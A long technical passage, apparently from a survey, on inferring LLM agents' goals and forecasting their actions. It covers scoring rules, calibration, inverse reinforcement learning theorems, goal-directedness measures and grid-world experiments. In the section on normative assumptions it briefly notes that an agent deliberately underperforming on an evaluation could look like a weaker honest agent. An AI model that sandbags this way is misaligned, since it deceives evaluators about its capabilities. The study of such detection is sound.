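To measure calibration, the observer sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened:

calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

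In the last section, an observer who assumed β = 3 gave a probability of 0.91 that the booking agent's next call would favour A, and one who assumed β = 1 gave 0.61. Suppose the agent actually favours A 65% of the time. The table gives each forecast's average score over many such calls.

| Forecast for A | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (β = 3) | 65% | 0.904 | 0.295 | 0.26 |
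| 0.61 (β = 1) | 65% | 0.651 | 0.229 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 (coin flip) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 (true frequency) | 65% | 0.647 | 0.228 | 0.00 |

The two goal models are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than the coin flip. On every other measure the β = 3 model is worse than the coin flip, so an observer who used it would have done better with no model. The inferred goal may still be right. The model scores badly because of the 35% of calls that favour B, each of which adds a penalty of 2.41.

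Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability (*Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, 2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), citing work by Ferrer and Ramos, reports that calibration error is not proper. It can reward a forecast that is nearly useless. Suppose the booking agent favours A on 95% of calls when the user is paying and on 35% when an employer is, with equal numbers of each. An observer who always forecasts 0.65 has a calibration error of zero, and so does one who forecasts 0.95 when the user is paying and 0.35 when the employer is. The second observer's log loss is better, at 0.42 compared with 0.65. Calibration error also depends on how the forecasts are binned, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification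 via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that there is no best default for choosing the bins. It makes sense to rank models by a proper score and use calibration error to diagnose the ones that score poorly.

### Confidence about actions and confidence about goals

The β = 3 observer gave a probability of 0.91 that the next call would favour A and 0.95 that the agent's goal was A. Anyone with a log can check predictions of the first kind by collecting the forecasts near 0.91 and counting how many came true. The log doesn't record the goal, so the second kind can be checked only if an experimenter set the goal and hid it from the observer. For example, the experimenter might tell half of the agents to find the cheapest flight (goal A) and half to find the earliest. If the observer is well calibrated, about 95% of the runs in which it gave A a probability near 0.95 should have had the cheapest-flight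 instruction. Strictly, this tests the observer's probabilities for the instruction rather than the goal, since an agent can receive an instruction and act on something else.

An observer can be calibrated about an agent's actions without being calibrated about its goals. Suppose an agent wants the cheapest flight, which is nearly always the one with the fewest extras. An observer who thinks the agent dislikes extras will predict its bookings well until the cheapest flight has more extras than another. An observer can also be right about the goal but predict actions badly, for example if they overestimate β and so expect far fewer mistakes than the agent makes.

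A forecast that the whole task will succeed is different from a forecast of the agent's actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studies confidence in task success and warns that a score pooled over all steps reflects step depth and task difficulty as well as real foresight. Pooled scores for action forecasts have the same weakness. The last call before a booking is often easy to guess, and a benchmark with many short, easy tasks will inflate any model's score.

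### What a goal model has to beat

Uniform choice gives every available action the same probability and is the weakest baseline. Predictions based on how often the agent uses each tool will usually be better, and also using the latest call will improve them further. Jia and Li (2025), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 tool calls by an LLM agent doing simulated science experiments. They measured uncertainty about the next tool in bits, where removing one bit halves the number of equally likely options. Frequencies alone left 3.50 bits, or about 11 options. Knowing the last tool reduced this to 2.52 bits, and knowing the last two reduced it to 1.93, or about four options. The agent followed 88.7% of its moves to a new place by looking around. Jia and Li seem to have taken these figures from the same calls in which they counted the sequences, so forecasts of new calls would be somewhat worse, but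 simple counts clearly make the next tool much easier to predict. Predicting that the agent will repeat its last action is a cruder baseline that works best when the agent is stuck.

An imitation model learns from past runs what an agent tends to do next, without any theory of why. Engineers already use goal-free predictors to save time, by running an agent's predicted next tool call before the agent asks for it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports that faster language models predicted up to 55% of next actions. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a prediction as correct only if the tool and all its arguments matched. On airline customer-service tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 37.2% of its own next calls when asked before it had reasoned, while a smaller model from the same family predicted 25.4%. Training Qwen3-4B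 to do the tasks and predict its own calls raised its accuracy to 68.0%, but also changed the agent whose calls it was predicting.

The last baseline is a planner that follows the written instruction literally. If the instruction were to book a trip in time for a Friday meeting, the planner would give equal probability to every flight that arrives in time.

Some results look weaker against these baselines. Okcu and colleagues used IRL to fit a reward function, built from the model's internal activations, to an LLM agent crossing a grid. On held-out states, it predicted 29.2% of the moves the agent made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Choosing uniformly among the four moves would get 25%. But without reasoning the agent heavily favoured some moves, so always guessing the most common one would probably have matched the reward function's 29.2%. At points sampled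 throughout the agent's reasoning, the move it leaned towards was among the best for reaching the goal 76.7% of the time, so an observer who simply assumed it was trying to follow its instructions might well have beaten 45.2%.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared inverse planning with models that have no explicit goals. LLM agents did chores in a household simulator with 19 high-level tools, and each method had to name the tool the agent would use just before the end of the run. The inverse planner, AutoToM, was right 5% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that read the log and guessed was right 33% of the time. The paper's own method was right 54% of the time. It has a language model write short programs that reproduce the agent's behaviour, then weighs them with Bayes' rule.

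This is a bad result for inverse planning, but it is hard to know how far it generalises. AutoToM relied on a language model to propose goals and beliefs, and the three models available to it were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters. It scored exactly zero with two of them. Random guessing would score higher, so it may have been failing to produce usable answers. A stronger language model might help it a good deal, though it would presumably help the other methods too.

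### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned the comparison with uniform choice into a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the policy of an agent that pursues U with rationality β, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers every decision in a run, and the expectation E averages over what the real agent does. Each term is the log score of the goal model minus that of uniform choice. The name comes from π_β being the most random policy that achieves its level of success at obtaining U, as in the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. For a single decision, π_β is the Boltzmann rule.

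As before, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 0.69. With cheese worth 1 and no cheese −1, the β that predicts it best is ln 2, or about 0.69, because exp(0.69) / (exp(0.69) + exp(−0.69)) = 0.8. The booking agent that favours A 65% of the time scores 0.693 − 0.647 = 0.05 nats per call, so it is much less directed at the cheapest flight than the mouse is at the cheese. Scored the same way, the β = 3 forecast gets −0.21.

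Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best β halves and the predicted policy stays the same. Some other predictive scores do change. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, a model with β fixed at 1 has an average log score of −0.13. Doubling the utilities improves this to −0.018, although the mouse's behaviour is the same.

The best β can also be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too, with β = −0.69. Similarly, an agent that always booked the most expensive flight would score as high for the goal of saving money as one that always booked the cheapest. This is because MEG measures how well U predicts behaviour, and someone who knows that an agent always books the most expensive flight can predict its choice perfectly. For anyone who wants to distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it, MacDermott and colleagues suggest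 giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance.

MEG depends on the task as well as the agent. Its upper limit is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions, so long runs with many tools can score higher than short ones. Comparisons between tasks should therefore use the score per decision. MEG is also low for easy goals. In a small simulated world with a cliff, enlarging the area that counted as the goal lowered an optimal agent's score, because more policies would have reached the goal anyway. By the same logic, an agent that books some flight to Chicago gives little evidence of wanting anything in particular.

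The formula chooses β to suit the behaviour that it then scores, and when the utility function is unknown it chooses that too, so MEG is a measure of fit. With thousands of runs and one parameter this hardly matters. With a neural network as the utility function and a few dozen runs, it matters a lot. An observer can turn MEG into a test by choosing U and β on one set of runs and calculating the score on another, where it can fall below zero. (Everitt and colleagues take a different approach and judge an agent against what its own abilities would allow.)

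### Agents and devices

Uniform choice is a weak baseline. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used a stronger one in *Agents and Devices*. They compared two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent explanation, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and makes a wrong move with some probability. In the device explanation, a rule determines its next move from what is in front of it and its last move. They averaged over all the goals and error rates for the agent explanation and over all the rules for the device explanation, gave each explanation a prior of one half, and applied Bayes' rule. The table gives the total log loss of each explanation.

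| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of d in log loss corresponds to odds of exp(d), so the odds for the agent explanation on the straight path to the balloon are more than 900 to 1. The agent explanation also had the lower loss on the poor route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. For the triangle that changed target, it had the lower loss only because the researchers allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent explanation's loss was 92.1, and the device explanation scored better.

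This test is also stricter than MEG. The loss of a Bayesian average over a whole run equals the sum of its losses when it predicts each move from the moves before it, so neither model can use parameters chosen after the run.

The comparison picks the better of two explanations even when both predict poorly. For the random triangle, Bayes' rule gives the device explanation a probability of 92%, but treating every move as equally likely would have had a loss of 138.6 over the 100 steps, lower than either explanation's. The result also depends on which devices are included. The ones here could react only to the square ahead and their last move. A model trained on thousands of an LLM agent's runs is also a device in this sense, and would be much harder for a goal-based explanation to beat.

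### A fair test for a tool-using agent

A test on the booking agent has to start by defining the agent's actions. *SPORK* (2026) reports that, on five benchmarks, early guesses at an agent's next tool were right 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, but guesses that included the exact arguments were right only 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. Scoring only tool names would make the test too easy, while scoring exact text would penalise an observer for predicting "Boston" when the agent wrote "BOS". A reasonable compromise is to forecast the tool and then a class of arguments that matters to the goals, such as whether the agent opens the cheapest flight, the earliest or another. Equivalent calls go in one class, and a class for everything else keeps the log loss finite. Many actions may be sensible at a given step, so the score should depend on what the agent did, not what it ought to have done.

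The timing of the forecast matters just as much. On one benchmark in the same study, accuracy in predicting exact arguments rose from 7.6% at the start of the agent's reasoning to 97.5% at the end, when the agent has more or less stated its decision. The observer should therefore forecast before the reasoning begins, and see reasoning from earlier steps only if the baselines see it too.

The researchers should write down the candidate goals before looking at any test runs. For the booking agent, these might be the lowest fare, the earliest arrival, several trade-offs between the two, and finishing in as few calls as possible. The list also needs a "none of these" entry, whose forecasts come from the imitation model. If the posterior shifts towards that entry, the agent's habits predict its behaviour better than any listed goal does. In half of the tasks, the experimenter sets the goal and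 hides from the models both the instruction and any agent message that reveals the goal. The researchers can then check whether the probabilities assigned to goals are calibrated. In the other half, the experimenter gives every model an ordinary, incomplete instruction, and the researchers test whether goals inferred from behaviour give better predictions than a planner that takes the instruction literally.

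With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the observer could fit the models on 50 tasks, choose settings such as β on 20, and keep 30 for the test. All ten runs of a task must go in the same set. In each test run, the observer watches the first few calls, updates the probabilities of the goals and forecasts the rest. The researchers then repeat the test tasks with reworded prompts, and again in another harness, without refitting anything. The test in another harness should also include a rival method that doesn't infer goals. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes each combination of model and harness by the probabilities it assigns to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. It found that the effects of changing parts of the harness roughly add up, though less reliably for some parts than for others. An observer could therefore forecast behaviour in a new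 harness by adding up the effects of its parts.

Many of the test tasks should put the goals in conflict with each other and with the agent's habits. If the cheapest flight is also the earliest and appears first in the list, every model will predict that the agent chooses it. Listing it second, or having it arrive at midnight, makes the models' predictions differ.

The main result should be the difference in log loss per decision between the goal model and the best baseline, reported separately for each level of difficulty and for early and late steps. Steps within a run depend on one another, so the margin of error has to come from resampling whole tasks. Measuring calibration takes a lot of data. Even if the observer were perfectly calibrated, 86% to 94% of 200 independent forecasts of 0.9 could easily come true.

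Researchers can estimate the best possible score by restarting the agent many times from the same point in a run and counting what it does, much as Arghal and colleagues did on their grids. If the booking agent chooses A in 65% of the restarts, no forecast can have an expected log loss below 0.647. The β = 1 forecast, at 0.651, therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the possible improvement over a coin flip, even though it names the wrong call about a third of the time.

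## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

Observing more runs of an agent gives a better estimate of its policy, but even an observer who knew the policy exactly could not always infer the agent's goal. Researchers have proved many results on how much uncertainty about the goal remains and when it matters for prediction.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, they are the ones that satisfy, for every action a,

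(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of every state. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy π and when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state, so the condition means that the agent never gains by departing from its policy for one step.

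A constant reward, such as the zero reward mentioned earlier, always satisfies this condition, so further observations can never rule it out. Some of the other ambiguity is only a matter of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But some of it concerns what the agent wants, as in an example from Amin and Singh where an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on a shortest path to x.

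Agents that make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than perfect ones. An observer who sees a perfectly rational agent always book the cheap flight learns only that it prefers that flight. But if a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 books it 65% of the time, the observer can also infer that the agent values it ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 points more than the other flight. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how far this kind of randomness resolves the ambiguity about an agent's rewards.

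It doesn't resolve all of it. An observer can still change the reward by "potential shaping":

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering state s′ and gives up Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting multiplies the later amount by γ, so the two cancel. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such ambiguity is low as long as the observer uses the reward in the environment where they inferred it. In that environment, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann agent rank its possible policies in the same order. If actions have different results or the discount rate changes, these rewards can rank policies differently from one another, even if the observer's model of the agent was correct.

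### Separating the goal from the planner

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer p and R from it.

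Suppose a booking agent always takes the $180 flight over the $260 one. It could have the goal of saving money and choose the best action for it, or have the goal of spending as much as possible and choose the worst. If R is the reward for saving money, the first agent maximises R and the second minimises −R. They make the same choice on every route and at every price, so more observations can't distinguish them. The same is true of planners that make mistakes. For any planner p, one can define a planner −p that treats each reward as p treats its negative, and (−p, −R) then produces exactly the same policy as (p, R).

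The pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), even though an agent that always fails at its own goal may seem a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length.

A preference for simplicity can even favour planner-reward pairs that explain nothing. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Any pair that fits the agent can be run to produce its policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy, and these two add only a few lines of code to it. A sensible account of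 a person's goals and biases is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

That last step is a conjecture, and it is the easiest part of the argument to resist. If the shortest description of a booking agent's behaviour is a program that searches for flights and compares their fares, then the supposedly empty explanation contains that program, and an observer who reads it will find something like a planner and a goal. Similarly, physicists could put everything into a "law" that lists every event in history, but nobody concludes from this that they can't separate laws from starting conditions. This reply doesn't settle the sign of the goal, though, because a program that picks the lowest fare could belong to an agent that is trying to save money and succeeding or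 one that is trying to spend it and failing.

All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them does not affect forecasts about the same agent, but it does affect forecasts about a more capable one. A saver that gets better at planning will find cheaper flights, while a spender that stops failing will find more expensive ones.

### Adding assumptions about goals

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must share some of them.

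The same behaviour can suggest different goals in different contexts. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, nobody thought he had tried to lose and failed. But a parent playing a small child may well try to lose and fail, because the child misses the chance to win. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about contexts like these. Even GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win a match against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and that his intentions were hard to judge if he was playing his young daughter. A language model could therefore supply the missing assumptions by turning a description of behaviour and context into a list of likely goals.

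This is a good way to rule out absurd goals such as the incompetent spender's, but it is less reliable for choosing between plausible ones. The assumptions come from text about people, and LLM agents fail in ways that people don't. A person who kept issuing the same broken edit command until somebody stopped them would seem to be refusing to work, whereas Kimi K3 may have been stuck. An observer also can't check the assumptions against the same log they are using the assumptions to interpret. As before, checking them requires agents whose goals an experimenter has set.

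Instructed agents are an easy test because the assumption that an agent wants what it was told to want is already correct for most of them. An agent that deliberately does badly on an evaluation is a harder case. Its log might look the same as that of a less able agent doing its best, and the observer's choice between these explanations would then depend on what they assumed beforehand.

### When the choice rule is wrong

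An observer who assumes a planner to infer an agent's reward will usually get the planner slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which of these mistakes still let the observer infer a usable reward. They give the observer unlimited data, so any error comes from the assumed planner.

The assumption that the agent is perfectly optimal tolerates no mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, an observer with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly, because IRL can make up for the error by rescaling the reward. The β = 3 observer of the booking agent could not do this because the value of a favoured call was fixed at one point.

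The Boltzmann rule also recovers the right optimal policies for any agent that has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best ones. An agent that picks the best flight 60% of the time, regardless of the stakes, meets this condition. An agent that reads only the first page of results doesn't, because it will usually book a different flight when the best one is on page two.

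Mistakes about the discount rate or the environment can cause far larger errors in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about how likely each action is to lead to each result, can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

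For example, suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 can either book a flight, which is worth 1 point, or place a hold that lapses at the next step, which is worth nothing. It usually books. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 could infer a reward of −196 points for placing the hold and 200 points for letting it lapse. This reward fits the agent's choices perfectly under the assumed γ, because the hold is still worth −196 + 0.98 × 200 = 0 points. Under the agent's actual γ, the hold is worth −196 + 0.99 × 200 = 2 points, so the inferred reward ranks it above the booking.

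An observer's mistake about the environment has a similar effect. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points when a search succeeds and subtracts 100 when it times out. An observer who thinks half of all searches succeed will conclude that these rewards make no difference to the agent, but if 51% succeed, each search is worth two points on average.

The main limitation of the theorems is that they rely on rewards few people would propose. They show that the method has no guarantee, but not that large errors are typical. A prior that favours small and simple rewards would exclude both examples, and Skalse and Abate accept that a restriction of this kind might avoid the problem, as long as it still allows the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of the agent caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

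Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preference. An agent that books the cheap flight 50.1% of the time and one that books it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but ten runs are too few to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every choice rule that varies smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann rule, has this problem. In their longer 2024 paper, they add that the proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be unusual.

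In all of these cases, the inferred reward still predicts the behaviour the observer fitted it to, as long as the observer uses it with the same wrong discount rate in the same environment. It may give wrong predictions of what the agent will do in a different environment.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

IRL usually treats the environment as known and the goal as unknown. Bellot and colleagues study nearly the reverse case, in which the observer can measure the agent's utility, for example because it is the training signal, but doesn't know the agent's internal model of the world. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it, and that something in that environment then changes.

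The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the data, some other decision is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise the number of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows who recovers in the original data, and who would recover with the second drug according to two internal models the AI might have.

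| Type | Original blood pressure | Data: A | Data: B | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

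Both models fit the original data exactly and are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good. The other three types never had good blood pressure in the data, so the AI could believe anything about how the treatments would work on them. It will choose B under model 1 and A under model 2. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing the AI's goal and having perfect data on its past.

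Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the AI has no other information about the patient, checking this condition amounts to a worst-case calculation. Suppose the 60% of patients whose situation is new all recover with A and none recover with B. Then B cures 40% of all patients and A cures 20% + 60% = 80%, so B is worse by 0.4. If the new patients all recover with B and none with A, then A is worse by 0.8. Either treatment could be the worse one, so the observer can't rule out either.

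The prediction gets easier if the new condition was already common. Suppose that B still cured everyone with good blood pressure and A cured half of them. The observer could then rule out A if more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure. Similarly, suppose an engineer replaces a flight search that sometimes returned live prices with one that always does. The agent's past behaviour predicts its new behaviour better if live prices were already common.

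Data from several environments also narrow the range of possible behaviour. But if the AI gets only vague information about a change, for example that something about blood pressure is different but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data (Theorem 3).

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, B's worst case falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI has instead adopted its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement is good, B's worst case is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how that idea relates to the measured one, the worst case is −1, and the data are no help. If an agent notices only large differences in utility, the observer needs a correspondingly larger margin before ruling anything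 out.

### Designing environments to find the goal

An observer who can choose the environments can learn much more about an agent's reward. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can decide what every action leads to. They assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and behaves optimally in each.

The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble on the best and worst states. If a booking agent prefers a guaranteed $220 direct flight to an even chance of its best and worst outcomes, the flight is worth at least 0.5 to it on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The next gamble offers a 75% chance of the best outcome, and each answer halves the range of possible values. One environment can contain a gamble for every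 state at once, so about 19 environments are enough for 64 states and a precision of 1%: six to find the best state, six to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation, Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and none on the rest. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. They therefore propose an algorithm that chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. In the example with squares x and y, the observer can add walls and find that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. This shows that the agent values y, and the observer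 can start to compare its value with that of x. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify the reward, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

None of this distinguishes the saver from the incompetent spender, because they make the same choices in every maze. Amin and Singh can identify R only because they assume the agent is good at maximising it.

### Where LLM agents break the assumptions

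The assumption that the reward stays the same is doubtful for an LLM agent. Most changes to its environment reach it as changes to its prompt, and the new text may change what it pursues as well as what it can do. A model might also treat a choice between a $220 flight and a lottery over flights as a test, because such a choice would be strange on a travel site.

LLM agents aren't optimal either. In Amin and Singh's method, a single careless answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later answers can't correct this. Repeating each offer many times would help with random mistakes, but not with an agent that consistently misjudges gambles.

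Nobody sets a discount rate for a booking agent, and there may be no single number that describes how it weighs a result now against one ten calls later. The observer's model of the environment will also contain errors, because tools time out and websites change.

Bellot and colleagues consider grounding reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement learning in the environment in question. But a booking agent may never have used a particular airline's site before, and much of what it believes about fares may come from old text. The observer doesn't fully know the agent's utility either, because the instructions specify only part of it. Each set of theorems takes either the goal or the beliefs more or less as given, but an observer of LLM agents will often be unsure of both.

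An LLM agent is much easier to experiment on than a person or a mouse. A tester can restart it from the same point hundreds of times and change one fare between runs. This lets the tester check whether some of the theorems' assumptions hold, for example by seeing whether the agent shows the same preferences when the website looks different but the flights are the same.

### What a tester can still predict

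If the tasks and tools stay the same, the observer doesn't have to choose between goals that fit the agent's policy equally well, because they all predict the same behaviour. For a Boltzmann agent, this includes behaviour from new starting points. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards that rank policies in the same order still do so wherever the agent starts.

When the environment changes in a known way, the observer can work out what each goal that fits the logs predicts, and rely on whatever the predictions have in common. Suppose again that the logs fit both an agent that wants low fares and one that dislikes extras. A new route has a $150 fare with a checked bag, a $170 fare with no extras, and a $400 fare with a bag and lounge access. The first agent will book the $150 fare and the second will book the $170 fare. The observer can't tell which of these to expect, but if those are the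 only goals left, they can be fairly confident that the agent won't pay $400. Because the two goals predict different bookings, the route is also a good test of which one is right.

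## Experiments in grid worlds and block worlds

In the booking example, nobody can say for certain which call is best, because the instruction doesn't specify how much a punctual arrival is worth. Grid worlds and block worlds avoid this problem because the researcher defines the map, the legal moves and the goal, and a search algorithm such as A* finds the shortest routes. Each move is then either on a shortest route or a mistake, so researchers can count the mistakes exactly. The observer can also use the stated goal to forecast every step, and only has to estimate how often the agent will depart from that forecast.

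### Accuracy on larger and harder grids

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells. They used six densities of obstacles, from an empty room to a maze with no loops, and generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density. At every step, they showed the agent the whole map in the prompt, told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and asked for one move. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route needed.

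On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% in empty rooms and 66.6% in the mazes, and it averaged about 87% over all conditions. An observer who assumed that the agent had the goal given in its instructions could therefore have narrowed most steps to one or two moves and been right nearly nine times in ten.

Calibration is harder. Suppose an observer knows the agent's goal and learns from the smallest grids to give a probability of 0.973 that its next move will be optimal. On the largest grids, that forecast has a log loss of 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from always giving a probability of 0.5. Forecasting the true frequency of optimal moves on those grids would give a log loss of 0.52.

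In an open grid, a wrong step usually adds two moves, one away and one back, however large the grid is. A Boltzmann rule with a fixed β therefore predicts much the same error rate everywhere, and an observer using it would not have expected accuracy to fall with distance from the goal. An agent that looks only a limited number of steps ahead would do worse when the goal is far away. Accuracy did fall with distance, roughly linearly over the first 20 steps, but with grid size and density held fixed, distance had much effect only on the larger grids. A limit on planning is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

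The agent might also misread large maps. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used their probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, then worked out the best move on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one, so false beliefs could account for many of the mistakes. In the mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes, the share was only 37.4%.

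The reconstructed map was worse than the true one at predicting the agent's moves, though. Only 82.5% of the moves were optimal on it. The probes blur the positions of the agent and the goal, which can make a wrong move look right by accident.

The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or to the success rate. This is good evidence that the agent's overall competence doesn't depend on the grid's orientation, but weaker evidence about individual moves. An agent biased towards moving right would do better when the goal was on the right and worse on the reflected grid, but the two effects would cancel out in the average if the random grids had about as many goals on the left. Knowing about this bias would still help an observer predict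 individual moves.

### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. GPT-OSS-20B did this in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

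In the grid without a door, fewer than 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so moves drawn towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. An agent that made mistakes at random would also step towards the key fairly often. In the grid with two routes, an indifferent agent would take the key about half the time, but an agent that tended to turn one way might take it more often without noticing it. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key and found that the agent's routes often differed, but they don't report how often it took the same side. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

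Even a weak pull of this kind can mislead an inverse planner. Suppose fetching the useless key adds two steps, each step loses one point, and β is 2. An agent that wants only the goal would make the detour with probability 0.02. An agent that also wants the key, and values it at four points, would make it with probability 0.98. If the planner initially assigns a 10% probability to the agent also wanting the key, seeing one run with a detour raises that to 86%. The planner would then predict a detour in 85% of new runs on the same grid, but the real figure is 17%.

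Someone who had seen all the runs would make the subtler mistake of inferring that the agent values the key. With the same β, a pickup rate of 17% implies that the key is worth about 1.2 steps to the agent. The agent should then take the key 92% of the time when the routes with and without it are equally short, but it did so only 67.3% of the time. The observer could explain this by lowering β to 0.6 in that grid, with some justification, because only 76.0% of the agent's moves there were optimal, compared with 97.2% in the grid without a door. But an observer who can choose a new β for each grid can make this preference fit any pickup rate above one half.

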